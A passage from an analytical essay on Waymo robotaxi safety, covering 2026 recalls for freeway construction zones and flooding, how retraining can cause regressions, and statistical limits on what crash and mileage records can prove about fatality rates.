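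Waymo's figure of no citations since March is also hard to interpret, because schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. If the cars have stopped passing buses illegally, later changes are probably part of the reason, since the November 2025 update had not ended the violations.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on the 11th and five on the 19th. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction.

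In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because its software gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. Its repair improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote assistants could do more for a car that had entered a construction zone.

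All the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that Waymo had begun to resume freeway operations on 25 June and that public rides returned on 29 July.

The software repair did not end the incursions either. Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last three came three days after Waymo adjusted where its cars could drive, a change meant to reduce this risk, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*.

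| Waymo's measure in 2026 | Later incidents |
|---|---|
| After 19 April: temporary freeway restrictions and better information about closures | 18 May: seven cars |
| 16–29 June: new software for all driverless cars | 1 October to 6 November: eight incidents |
| 6 November: tighter limits on where the cars could drive | 9 November: three incidents |

Two incidents in early November led California to impose its ban. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* gives both dates and reports that the ban took effect on 11 November but became public only on 17 November.

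The California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a DMV statement that called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV noted that incidents in November happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective actions. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

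Waymo said the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes. The June recall covered 3,871 cars, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system and able to drive on freeways without a driver. The November recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet, including those with the sixth-generation system. Waymo called the circumstances unusual and said it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reports that, as of 30 November, the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

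Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for this problem on 6 November, but a few weeks of driving are too little to show whether a repair for such an unusual situation has worked.

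### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in anyway. Unlike the raincoat example, this was a failure to respond correctly to a hazard the software had detected.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. It wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on the day of the incident it had changed its maps and weather rules so that cars would avoid fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The final remedy was still in development when Waymo filed the report in May. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times (*Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid*) that the company had found "an area of improvement", and Waymo said it was working on further software safeguards.

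The restrictions may not have been enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

Keeping cars away from a hazard can, if it works, reduce deaths as much as improving the software. But it makes encounters less frequent without making the car better at handling them. If a storm floods a road that is open under the weather rules, a car that reaches the water may make the same mistake as before. The full risk also returns if the company lifts the restriction before repairing the software. Developers should therefore record the kinds of failure they have repaired separately from the kinds their cars only avoid.

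### How retraining can fail

A repair can fail because engineers retrain the network on recorded examples that cover only some of the situations a person would call the same kind. If every example shows a school bus on a straight road in daylight, the network may improve there but still fail on a bend at dusk. A repair can also correct one cause of a behaviour while another continues to produce it, as when the remote assistant in Michigan gave the wrong answer.

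Retraining can also create new failures, because the same adjustable values affect the network's response to many different objects. A toy version of the raincoat example has only two such values, called weights. The software gives each object a score,

$$s = w_1 \times \text{yellowness} + w_2 \times \text{human shape},$$

and treats the object as a person if $s$ is above zero. Suppose that $w_1 = -3$ and $w_2 = 2$. A child in a yellow raincoat, with a value of 1 for both features, scores $-1$, so the software takes her for a road sign.

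Retraining on this example raises both weights, say by 1, to $-2$ and $3$. The child now scores $+1$, and the software classifies her as a person. But American pedestrian crossing signs are also yellow, and they show a person walking. If such a sign has a value of 1 for yellowness and 0.8 for human shape, its score rises from $-1.4$ to $+0.4$. The car now brakes for the sign, which it used to handle correctly.

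Weights of $-4.5$ and $5$ would get both right, with a score of $+0.5$ for the child and $-0.5$ for the sign. Retraining on raincoats alone doesn't push the network towards those weights. The engineers would have to include the sign in the training examples, or at least test for it afterwards.

The same thing happens in a network with millions of weights. For a small training step of size $\eta$ that raises the score of example $x$, the score of another example $x'$ changes by about

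$$\Delta s(x') \approx \eta\, \nabla s(x) \cdot \nabla s(x'),$$

where $\nabla s(x)$ lists how strongly each weight affects the score of $x$. If the two lists largely agree, fixing one case raises the score of the other, which helps if both objects are people and harms if the other is a sign. If the lists have nothing in common, the other score stays the same. If they mostly conflict, the other score falls, and a pedestrian whom the software used to recognise may drop below zero.

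In a severe version of this, called catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while it trains on new material. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old examples into the new training data and by testing each new version on every failure they have recorded. These measures mainly protect the cases developers already have on record, and would not reliably catch damage to something the car had always done well and nobody had thought to test.

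Waymo's August 2025 release introduced a documented regression, but retraining may not have caused it. The company wrote only that it had changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do, which could mean a retrained network, new hand-written code or both. The failure came from an interaction between the new predictions and an older feature, which can also happen in conventional software.

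### Is end-to-end learning to blame?

Phil Koopman suspects that the underlying cause of the trouble on freeways is Waymo's move to end-to-end learning, in which the system learns from examples instead of following engineers' rules. According to Clubic, he told The Verge that Waymo has had trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the move. He thinks such a system makes mistakes when something familiar appears in an unusual context.

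The public record supports part of this explanation. Waymo confirmed that its cars had driven between cones in May, and it has acknowledged further incidents after its June repair. The explanation is plausible because cones, lanes and construction signs are all familiar objects. But nobody has shown publicly that end-to-end learning caused these failures, or that Waymo's older software would have avoided them.

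The timing is weak evidence because Waymo's cars would have met more freeway construction whatever software they ran. Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways only in November 2025, and added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. Waymo could separate the two explanations by running its older software on recordings of the same closures. If the older version stayed out of the closed lanes, Koopman's suspicion would be much better supported.

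### What imperfect repairs do to the arithmetic

A list of found kinds is not a list of removed ones. The fatality rate $\lambda$ from the first section needs one more quantity to show the difference. Let $g_i$ be the share of kind $i$'s risk that its repair removes, so that $g_i = 1$ for a perfect repair and $0$ for one that does nothing. With $F$ again the developer's list, the rate becomes

$$\lambda = r\Big(\sum_{i \in F}(1-g_i)\,p_i q_i + \sum_{i \notin F} p_i q_i\Big).$$

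A repair that makes matters worse would have a negative $g_i$.

In the invented fleet, perfect repairs would cut mishandled encounters from 100 per million miles to 25, all of unseen kinds. If repairs removed only 80% of the 75 failures of known kinds, 40 failures would remain in total, a 2.5-fold improvement instead of a fourfold one. If they removed half, 62.5 would remain, mostly of known kinds. Known kinds would cause more failures than unseen ones whenever repairs removed less than two-thirds of the known failures. A developer in that position would do better to improve its repairs than to look for more edge cases.

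Regressions also put a floor under the failure rate. Suppose each software release removes a fraction $a$ of the current failures but introduces $b$ new ones per million miles. The rate after release $k+1$ is

$$R_{k+1} = (1-a)R_k + b,$$

which settles at $b/a$. If each release removes 20% of failures and adds two per million miles, a fleet that starts at 100 reaches about 20 after ten releases and 11 after twenty, but never falls below 10. This floor has nothing to do with a heavy tail. A developer could lower it only by making better repairs or by introducing fewer faults.

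Each release is partly a new system, so miles driven on earlier versions are weaker evidence about the current one. Driving before August 2025 could not have revealed a school-bus fault that first appeared in that month's release. If a developer replaces its software every million miles, a new fault that causes a failure once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of causing none before the version that introduced it is replaced. Bishop and Bloomfield's bound has the same problem, because only the miles driven since a fault was introduced could have revealed it.

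Miles driven on earlier versions still provide some evidence about a new one, because much of the software usually stays the same and a developer can replay old recordings through the new version. But deciding how much of that evidence still applies requires knowing what changed, and the August release shows that a change to one function can alter another that engineers didn't modify.

Rare failures are the hardest to confirm as repaired. In the invented log, 250 of the 400 kinds appeared only once, and each of these would recur an average of about 0.56 times in another 10 million miles. The fleet would have to drive about 54 million miles without a recurrence of a typical one before the developer could be 95% confident that the repair had any effect. With a new release every million miles, the developer would have replaced the software more than fifty times by then.

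## What does a record of hundreds of millions of miles prove?

A simple way around the difficulty of counting kinds of edge case is to count the people hurt instead. The rate of fatal failure, $\lambda = r\sum p_i q_i$, includes every kind in proportion to how often it occurs and how often it kills. Each mile on the road tests the whole sum, including kinds nobody has imagined. If a fleet drives far enough with few deaths, the rate is probably low, however many kinds contribute to it.

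The strange city from earlier shows how strong this reply is. A log of 1,000 encounters could not reveal the city's million extra kinds, which together caused one death per 20 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver. Over that distance, the extra kinds would have caused 13 or 14 deaths on average, and the chance of no deaths would have been about one in 780,000. A record of no deaths over that distance could therefore rule out the strange city without identifying any of the extra kinds.

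The rarer a harm is, the more miles it takes to support a strong claim about its rate. Waymo's record is long enough to support such a claim for serious injuries, but it is still too short for deaths.

### The rule of three

Suppose fatal crashes happen independently at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve:

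$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statisticians' rule of three, the 95% upper bound after 100 million miles without a death is three deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate were higher than that, a car would drive that far without a death less than 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what else is known about the car.

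In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet had no higher a death rate, a developer would need $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

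To measure a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, a developer has to see about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root and $1.96/\sqrt{96} = 0.2$. At human drivers' death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before putting their cars on the road.

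Waymo now drives the 275 million miles that RAND calculated in about 16 months, because its customers pay for the testing. But it is driving those miles after launch, and its record includes deaths.

### Serious injuries

Waymo publishes its crash counts and mileage for five areas. The latest figures, through June 2026, cover 271.3 million rider-only miles: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. The company compares its cars with human drivers on the same types of road in the same places. It counts every crash in which another vehicle or person touched the moving or waiting car, regardless of fault, but excludes crashes into cars legally parked between trips.

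Waymo estimates that over that distance its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The second figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports a reduction of 55 crashes, or 94.82%, which implies that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes and Waymo's cars had three.

Waymo's cars had three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. If Waymo's true rate equalled the human one, the chance of three or fewer would be about $2 \times 10^{-21}$. Extending the rule of three to a count of three events gives an upper bound of 7.75 crashes, which is still 87% below the human figure.

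The result would also hold even if the data had large errors. Waymo needs police reports to classify injuries as serious, and it leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. If three of the unknown cases were also serious, the upper bound would rise to about 12 events, still a fifth of the human figure.

The human benchmark is a bigger uncertainty. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It puts the rate for human drivers in San Francisco at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police. Waymo also gives more weight to the streets its cars use most, while the IIHS study averages over the whole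 urban area.

If Waymo's benchmark for serious crashes in San Francisco were too high by the same factor of five, which is a harsh assumption, the number expected from human drivers in all five areas would fall from 58 to about 32. Waymo's three crashes would still be about 90% fewer, and the upper bound would still be 75% below the human figure. So the claim that Waymo's cars have been involved in far fewer serious crashes does not depend on every detail of Waymo's method being right.

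The evidence is weaker for any single city. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta. Waymo had none, but a fleet no safer than those drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time.

### Fatal crashes

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo car.

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
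| 19 January 2025 | San Francisco | A speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car |
| 14 September 2025 | Tempe, Arizona | A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo and fell; another car then hit the rider |
| 7 August 2026 | Dallas | An SUV hit a man crossing the street and threw him towards an empty Waymo in the opposite lane |

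Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025) reports that the Tempe driver fled, and cites Waymo's statement that the second impact came less than a second after the first. Waymo's report to the federal regulator, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, adds that the car had its turn signal on and was slowing to let a pedestrian cross the entrance to a parking lot when the motorcycle hit its left rear corner.

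Accounts of the Dallas crash differ on what hit the Waymo. Police said the SUV hit the man and then the Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo said the man struck the left rear of its car at about 5 mph.

Another crash may belong on this list. In late July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman who was pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle. ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) described her injuries as critical. If she later died, the count would be four.

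Another driver or rider apparently started the chain of events that led to each of these crashes. None of the public accounts describes an edge case that Waymo's software mishandled, though much of the detail about what the Waymo cars did comes from the company.

Only the first two deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. The Dallas crash happened after June, in a city that Waymo's comparison does not cover. To find what such small counts can show, one looks for the rate at which that many events or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For two events, for instance, the expected number $m$ must satisfy

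$$e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2}\right) = 0.05,$$

which gives $m = 6.30$.

A fair comparison needs a human rate that counts the same events on the same kinds of road. RAND's figure of 1.09 covers deaths on all American roads, including freeways, whereas Waymo's data cover its own vehicles in crashes on surface streets. Waymo illustrates the difference between counting crashes and counting crashed vehicles with two human-driven cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they had one crash in 200 miles, but each car crashed after 100. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles is therefore no worse than those drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles.

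Teoh and colleagues provide a better-matched comparison. In the areas and years they studied, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | As a share of the human rate |
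|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 79% |
| 2 | 2.32 | 105% |
| 3 | 2.86 | 130% |

Waymo has had two fatal crashes where human drivers would be expected to have six, a rate about two-thirds lower. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to draw a statistically significant conclusion about deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for them.

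If we count only deaths that a Waymo is known to have caused, there are none and we can use the bound for zero, but the human rate must then also exclude drivers who were not to blame. If half of the human involvements were blameless, a figure chosen only for illustration, the human rate would fall to 1.10 per 100 million miles. The bound for zero is also 1.10, so this comparison would show at most that Waymo's cars are no worse than human drivers.

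One more fatal crash can change the answer. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound falls below the human rate after 286 million miles, which Waymo would have reached around the end of July 2026 at 4 million miles a week. A third would raise the requirement to 352 million miles, adding about four months of driving. Anyone who checks the bound every week and announces success as soon as it falls below the human rate has the same problem as a developer who keeps recalculating the unseen share, because a lucky week may determine when they announce it.

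### Why the serious-injury figure doesn't carry over to deaths

If Waymo's cars have 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill, and the same reduction applies to fatal crashes alone, the expected number of fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles would have been about 0.3. The chance of two or more would have been 4%.

By Waymo's definitions, the fatal crashes in San Francisco and Tempe should be two of its three serious ones. Judging by the two benchmarks, only about one in ten serious crashes among human drivers is fatal. Waymo's higher share may be chance with so few events, but it may also be because the improvement varies greatly with the type of crash, as the company's figures show.

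| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Secondary crashes | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

A careful car can stop for red lights and avoid hitting pedestrians, but it can do much less about a speeding driver behind it or a person whom another car throws into its path. All three deaths involved dangers of the second kind. As Waymo's cars eliminate the crashes they can prevent, crashes caused by other people will make up a larger share of those that remain, and there is no reason to expect them to be as mild as the ones eliminated.

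A reporter outside Waymo found much the same pattern in the company's crash reports. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) covers reports of 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction. The mistakes Waymo's cars did make nearly always came from too much caution, such as stopping in a bad place.

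Excessive caution can be deadly, and Waymo's comparison may miss the deaths it causes. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. Four vehicles passed safely, but a fifth swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto a road below. Two people in the truck had back pain. If they had died, Waymo's comparison would not have counted their deaths, because nothing touched the Waymo. This contact requirement is consistent with police data on human drivers, which also omit vehicles that nobody hit, but it excludes harm that an overly cautious self-driving car may cause more often than a human driver does.

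Two other differences affect the comparison of fatality rates. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower impacts kill less often, so the human rate of 2.2 may be too high for the streets Waymo uses. About half of the Waymo cars in those crashes were also empty. An empty car puts fewer people at risk, but its crashes are little help in judging how safe the next passenger will be.

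### Starting with some evidence

The rule of three does not account for anything known about a new car before its first mile. In practice, a developer has tested the software in simulation, on closed tracks and with drivers at the wheel. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use this evidence without overstating it. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues developed a version for self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* and in the later study that also forecast Waymo's disengagements.

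Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a full prior, which gives a probability for every possible fatality rate, and few engineers could justify one. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less, such as a probability $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some very low value $\varepsilon$. They then search all the priors that fit this statement for the one that gives the least confidence after the road test.

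When the fleet has had no deaths, the worst prior is easy to find. To be as pessimistic as possible, put the whole probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, since any safer car would be more likely to produce a clean record. Put the remaining $1-\theta$ just above the highest acceptable rate $p$, where an unacceptable car is most likely to get through the test by luck. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is acceptable is

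$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives the distance that the fleet has to drive:

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\left[\ln\frac{C}{1-C} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\right].$$

The table applies this to RAND's human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, with $\varepsilon$ set at a hundredth of that rate. The last column uses the same method for a fleet that has had one death.

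| Initial confidence that the car is very safe | Miles for 95% confidence, no deaths | Miles for 99% confidence, no deaths | Miles for 95% confidence, one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million | 1.11 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million | 905 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million | 703 million |

A developer who starts out 50% confident needs almost exactly RAND's distance. One who can justify 90% confidence needs a quarter of that distance, and one who starts at 10% needs far more than the rule of three suggests. Prior evidence is therefore useful only if it is strong. The calculation can't show whether it is, so an overconfident developer will stop driving too soon.

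Under this method, a single death greatly increases the distance required. A belief that the car is very safe allows for the possibility that it is perfect, which one failure would rule out. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a floor, a failure rate that no real car could go below. In the last column, the floor is a thousandth of the human rate. Even then, one death more than triples the distance required for a developer who begins at 50% confidence.

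Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had set out a more general limit in 1993, in the paper that reported the diminishing returns of debugging. Suppose that a system has run for $n$ miles without failing and that nobody has any other evidence about it. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance of getting through a further $m$ miles is

$$\int_0^\infty n e^{-\lambda n}\, e^{-\lambda m}\, d\lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

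When $m$ equals $n$, this is one half, so after a clean record there is only an even chance that the next stretch of the same length will also be clean. If Waymo's software has not caused a death in 271 million miles, and we know nothing else about it, there is a 50% chance that it will cause at least one in the next 271 million, or about 16 months of driving.

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, where regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. One machine would take about 114,000 years to run that long. The target for cars is much less strict. At 25 mph, the fatality rate RAND used for human drivers is one death in 3.7 million hours, so a large fleet might be able to drive enough to test whether it meets that rate. Proving that a fleet is a hundred times safer than people would again be impractical, because it would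 take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

### Changing software, cities and roads

All these calculations assume that the rate stays the same, but Waymo's figures combine many software releases. The company says it pools them because smaller samples would have less statistical power. It also says it uses a separate review, not this comparison, to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

Suppose each release is in service for six weeks. At 4 million miles a week, it covers 24 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three puts an upper limit on its fatality rate of 12.5 per 100 million miles, nearly six times the human rate. That limit is too loose to reveal a dangerous new fault before the next update.

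For serious injuries, recent mileage alone is informative. Waymo reported a 92% reduction over 170.7 million miles to December 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% over 220 million to March 2026. Both figures are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, the same as in June. If so, there were none in the roughly 100 million miles of early 2026, when human drivers would have had about 20. The upper bound for that period alone would be about 86% below the human rate. This result is tentative because recent cases are the most likely to be still waiting for a police report. Even so, the good average does not seem to be due to older software.

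The record is harder to apply to new places. Waymo notes that none of its five areas has appreciable snowfall, and its comparison leaves out freeways, where it says it has driven too few miles. The 95% figure therefore excludes the construction-zone failures that led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways, and it would also exclude any death that resulted from such a failure. It excludes the school-bus violations too, because no car hit anybody.

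A crash record, like an estimate of the unseen share, applies only to the mix of situations that produced it. Waymo's results from different cities give some reassurance, since the reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. But all five cities are warm and American, so the results may not hold in the places robotaxis go next.

### When the whole fleet fails at once

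On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and by the company's account they crossed thousands of dark junctions. But some cars sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm what to do. So many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed, and stopped cars blocked traffic until Waymo suspended its service.

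A single car at a dark junction would hardly have mattered. The failure came from many cars needing the same help at once, so it would not have shown up in the same way when the fleet was small. Every Waymo also runs much the same software, and a bad update or a failed communications network could affect thousands of cars within minutes. Large numbers of human drivers rarely make the same mistake at the same time.

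Events like this break the assumption that crashes are independent, and adding miles doesn't restore it. If 1,000 cars drive in a city for a year, they accumulate a great many miles but are exposed to only one year of that city's storms, power cuts and earthquakes. City-years are therefore a better unit than miles for such events. Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024, for a total of roughly 15 city-years by mid-2026.

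By the rule of three, 15 city-years without a deadly fleet-wide failure give an upper bound of $3/15$ per city-year, or one failure every five years in each city. If each failure hypothetically killed ten people, that rate would mean about five deaths per 100 million miles, assuming about 40 million miles per city per year. This is more than four times the human rate that RAND used. Nothing suggests that the true risk is near this high, but 271 million miles cannot exclude it, and ten times as many cars in the same cities would not help.

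A fleet-wide failure can also cause harm that crash data don't record, for instance by delaying ambulances. During the power cut, the cars were standing still, so they would appear perfectly safe in most crash statistics.

### Who does the counting

Waymo selects the crashes, calculates the benchmarks and publishes the comparison. Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluation. Zipper (2026) answered "We Don't Know" in the headline of his Bloomberg article, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*

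That seems too sceptical about injuries. The company does more than most to let others check its work. It uses the crash reports that federal rules require, lists which ones it counted, offers the data for download, and has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. Hiding an injury from the regulator could bring legal penalties as well as embarrassment.

The IIHS study is the best independent test so far, although it covers only about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, leaving 977 incidents, then excluded those that were not real crashes, were not on public roads, or happened while a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

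Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That rate is 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. There were no deaths, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes.

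The study is not fully independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the descriptions. Its results also varied by city more than the headline suggests. Crashes were 76% less frequent than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco, and they were slightly more frequent in Austin, where there were few miles. The researchers warn that their method will become impractical as the number of reports grows. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that the current federal system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

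Outsiders can't do this calculation for other robotaxi companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's good record is no evidence about a competitor with different sensors and software.

### Miles with a human at the wheel

Companies often quote much larger totals that include miles driven with a person ready to take over. A crash-free mile of that sort shows that the car and the person together avoided a crash, but not what the car would have done alone.

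Suppose that the supervisor prevents a share $s$ of the deaths the software would otherwise cause. The observed rate is then $(1-s)\lambda$, so after $n$ supervised miles without a death the limit on the software's own rate is

$$\lambda \le \frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}.$$

A clean record is weaker evidence about the software when supervisors catch more of its errors. If they catch 90% of fatal errors, a developer needs ten times as many miles as it would without them, and if they catch 99%, it needs a hundred times as many, which raises RAND's figure from 275 million miles to 27.5 billion.

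Nobody knows $s$. Early takeovers obscure it, as they did California's disengagement figures, and a driver who has watched a nearly perfect system for hours may react too late. The share probably differs between kinds of failure. A person has time to correct a car that is drifting slowly towards a closed lane, but may have none if the car suddenly brakes hard on a freeway. A developer could estimate $s$ by replaying each takeover in simulation to see what would have happened without it, but the estimate would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

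Teoh and colleagues compared only driverless operation with human driving, because Waymo publishes its mileage only for cars with no human driver. They excluded 25 of the 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to report to the police from the company's crash rate, because those 25 happened outside driverless operation. They recommend that regulators require companies to report mileage by month and location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

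## Can the first fatal failure be foreseen from the edge cases before it?

The number of edge cases that a fleet survives before one kills somebody varies so much that it would be a poor guide to when the first death will come, even for a developer that knew exactly how dangerous its cars were. If the number were more consistent, a developer could count edge cases and stop driving before anyone died. That would give an earlier warning than a crash record, which shows how often cars kill people only after they have driven far enough for deaths to be likely.

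### Five hundred encounters or thirty thousand

Suppose that each encounter kills someone with probability $s$, independently of the others. This is the average over all kinds, $s = \sum p_i q_i$, so the death rate per mile is $rs$. For the first death to come at encounter $n$, the fleet has to survive $n-1$ encounters and then fail:

$$P(N = n) = (1-s)^{n-1}s.$$

The number of encounters up to the first fatal one follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/s$, where $s$ is the chance that an encounter is fatal. If one encounter in 10,000 is fatal, the first death comes after 10,000 encounters on average. The invented fleet has an encounter every 10,000 miles, so its first death comes after an average of 100 million miles, which makes it about as deadly as American drivers.

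The chance of surviving $n$ encounters without a death is about $e^{-sn}$. It falls to 95% after 513 encounters and to 5% after about 30,000. The middle 90% of such fleets would therefore have their first death between about 5 million and 300 million miles. The first death is more likely at the first encounter than at any other single encounter, because a first death at a later encounter requires the fleet to have survived all the earlier ones.

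A long run without a death doesn't make one more likely if the cars and roads haven't changed. If a fatal failure happens once every 10,000 encounters on average, a fleet that has survived 10,000 encounters will still go another 10,000, on average, before its first.

In practice the developer doesn't know $s$. If its only evidence is 1,000 encounters without a death, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of another $m$ encounters without one at about $1{,}000/(1{,}000+m)$. The middle 90% of outcomes now runs from 53 to 19,000 further encounters before the first death. The average number is infinite, because $s$ could still be almost zero.

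### Which kinds give a warning

An average also hides differences between kinds of failure. A car that hesitates at an unusual traffic light may do so thousands of times before anyone is hurt, but one that fails to detect a person in its lane may kill someone the first time. A developer can fix a kind of failure before it kills someone only if the developer has first recorded a case where it did no harm.

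Let $q$ be the chance that an encounter of one particular kind kills someone, and $w$ the chance that the developer records a non-fatal one. Unrecorded harmless encounters change nothing, so only the other two outcomes matter. The probability that the death comes before the first recorded warning is

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)w}.$$

| Chance that an encounter kills | Death comes first if the developer records every harmless encounter | One in ten | One in 1,000 |
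|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 53% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9% |

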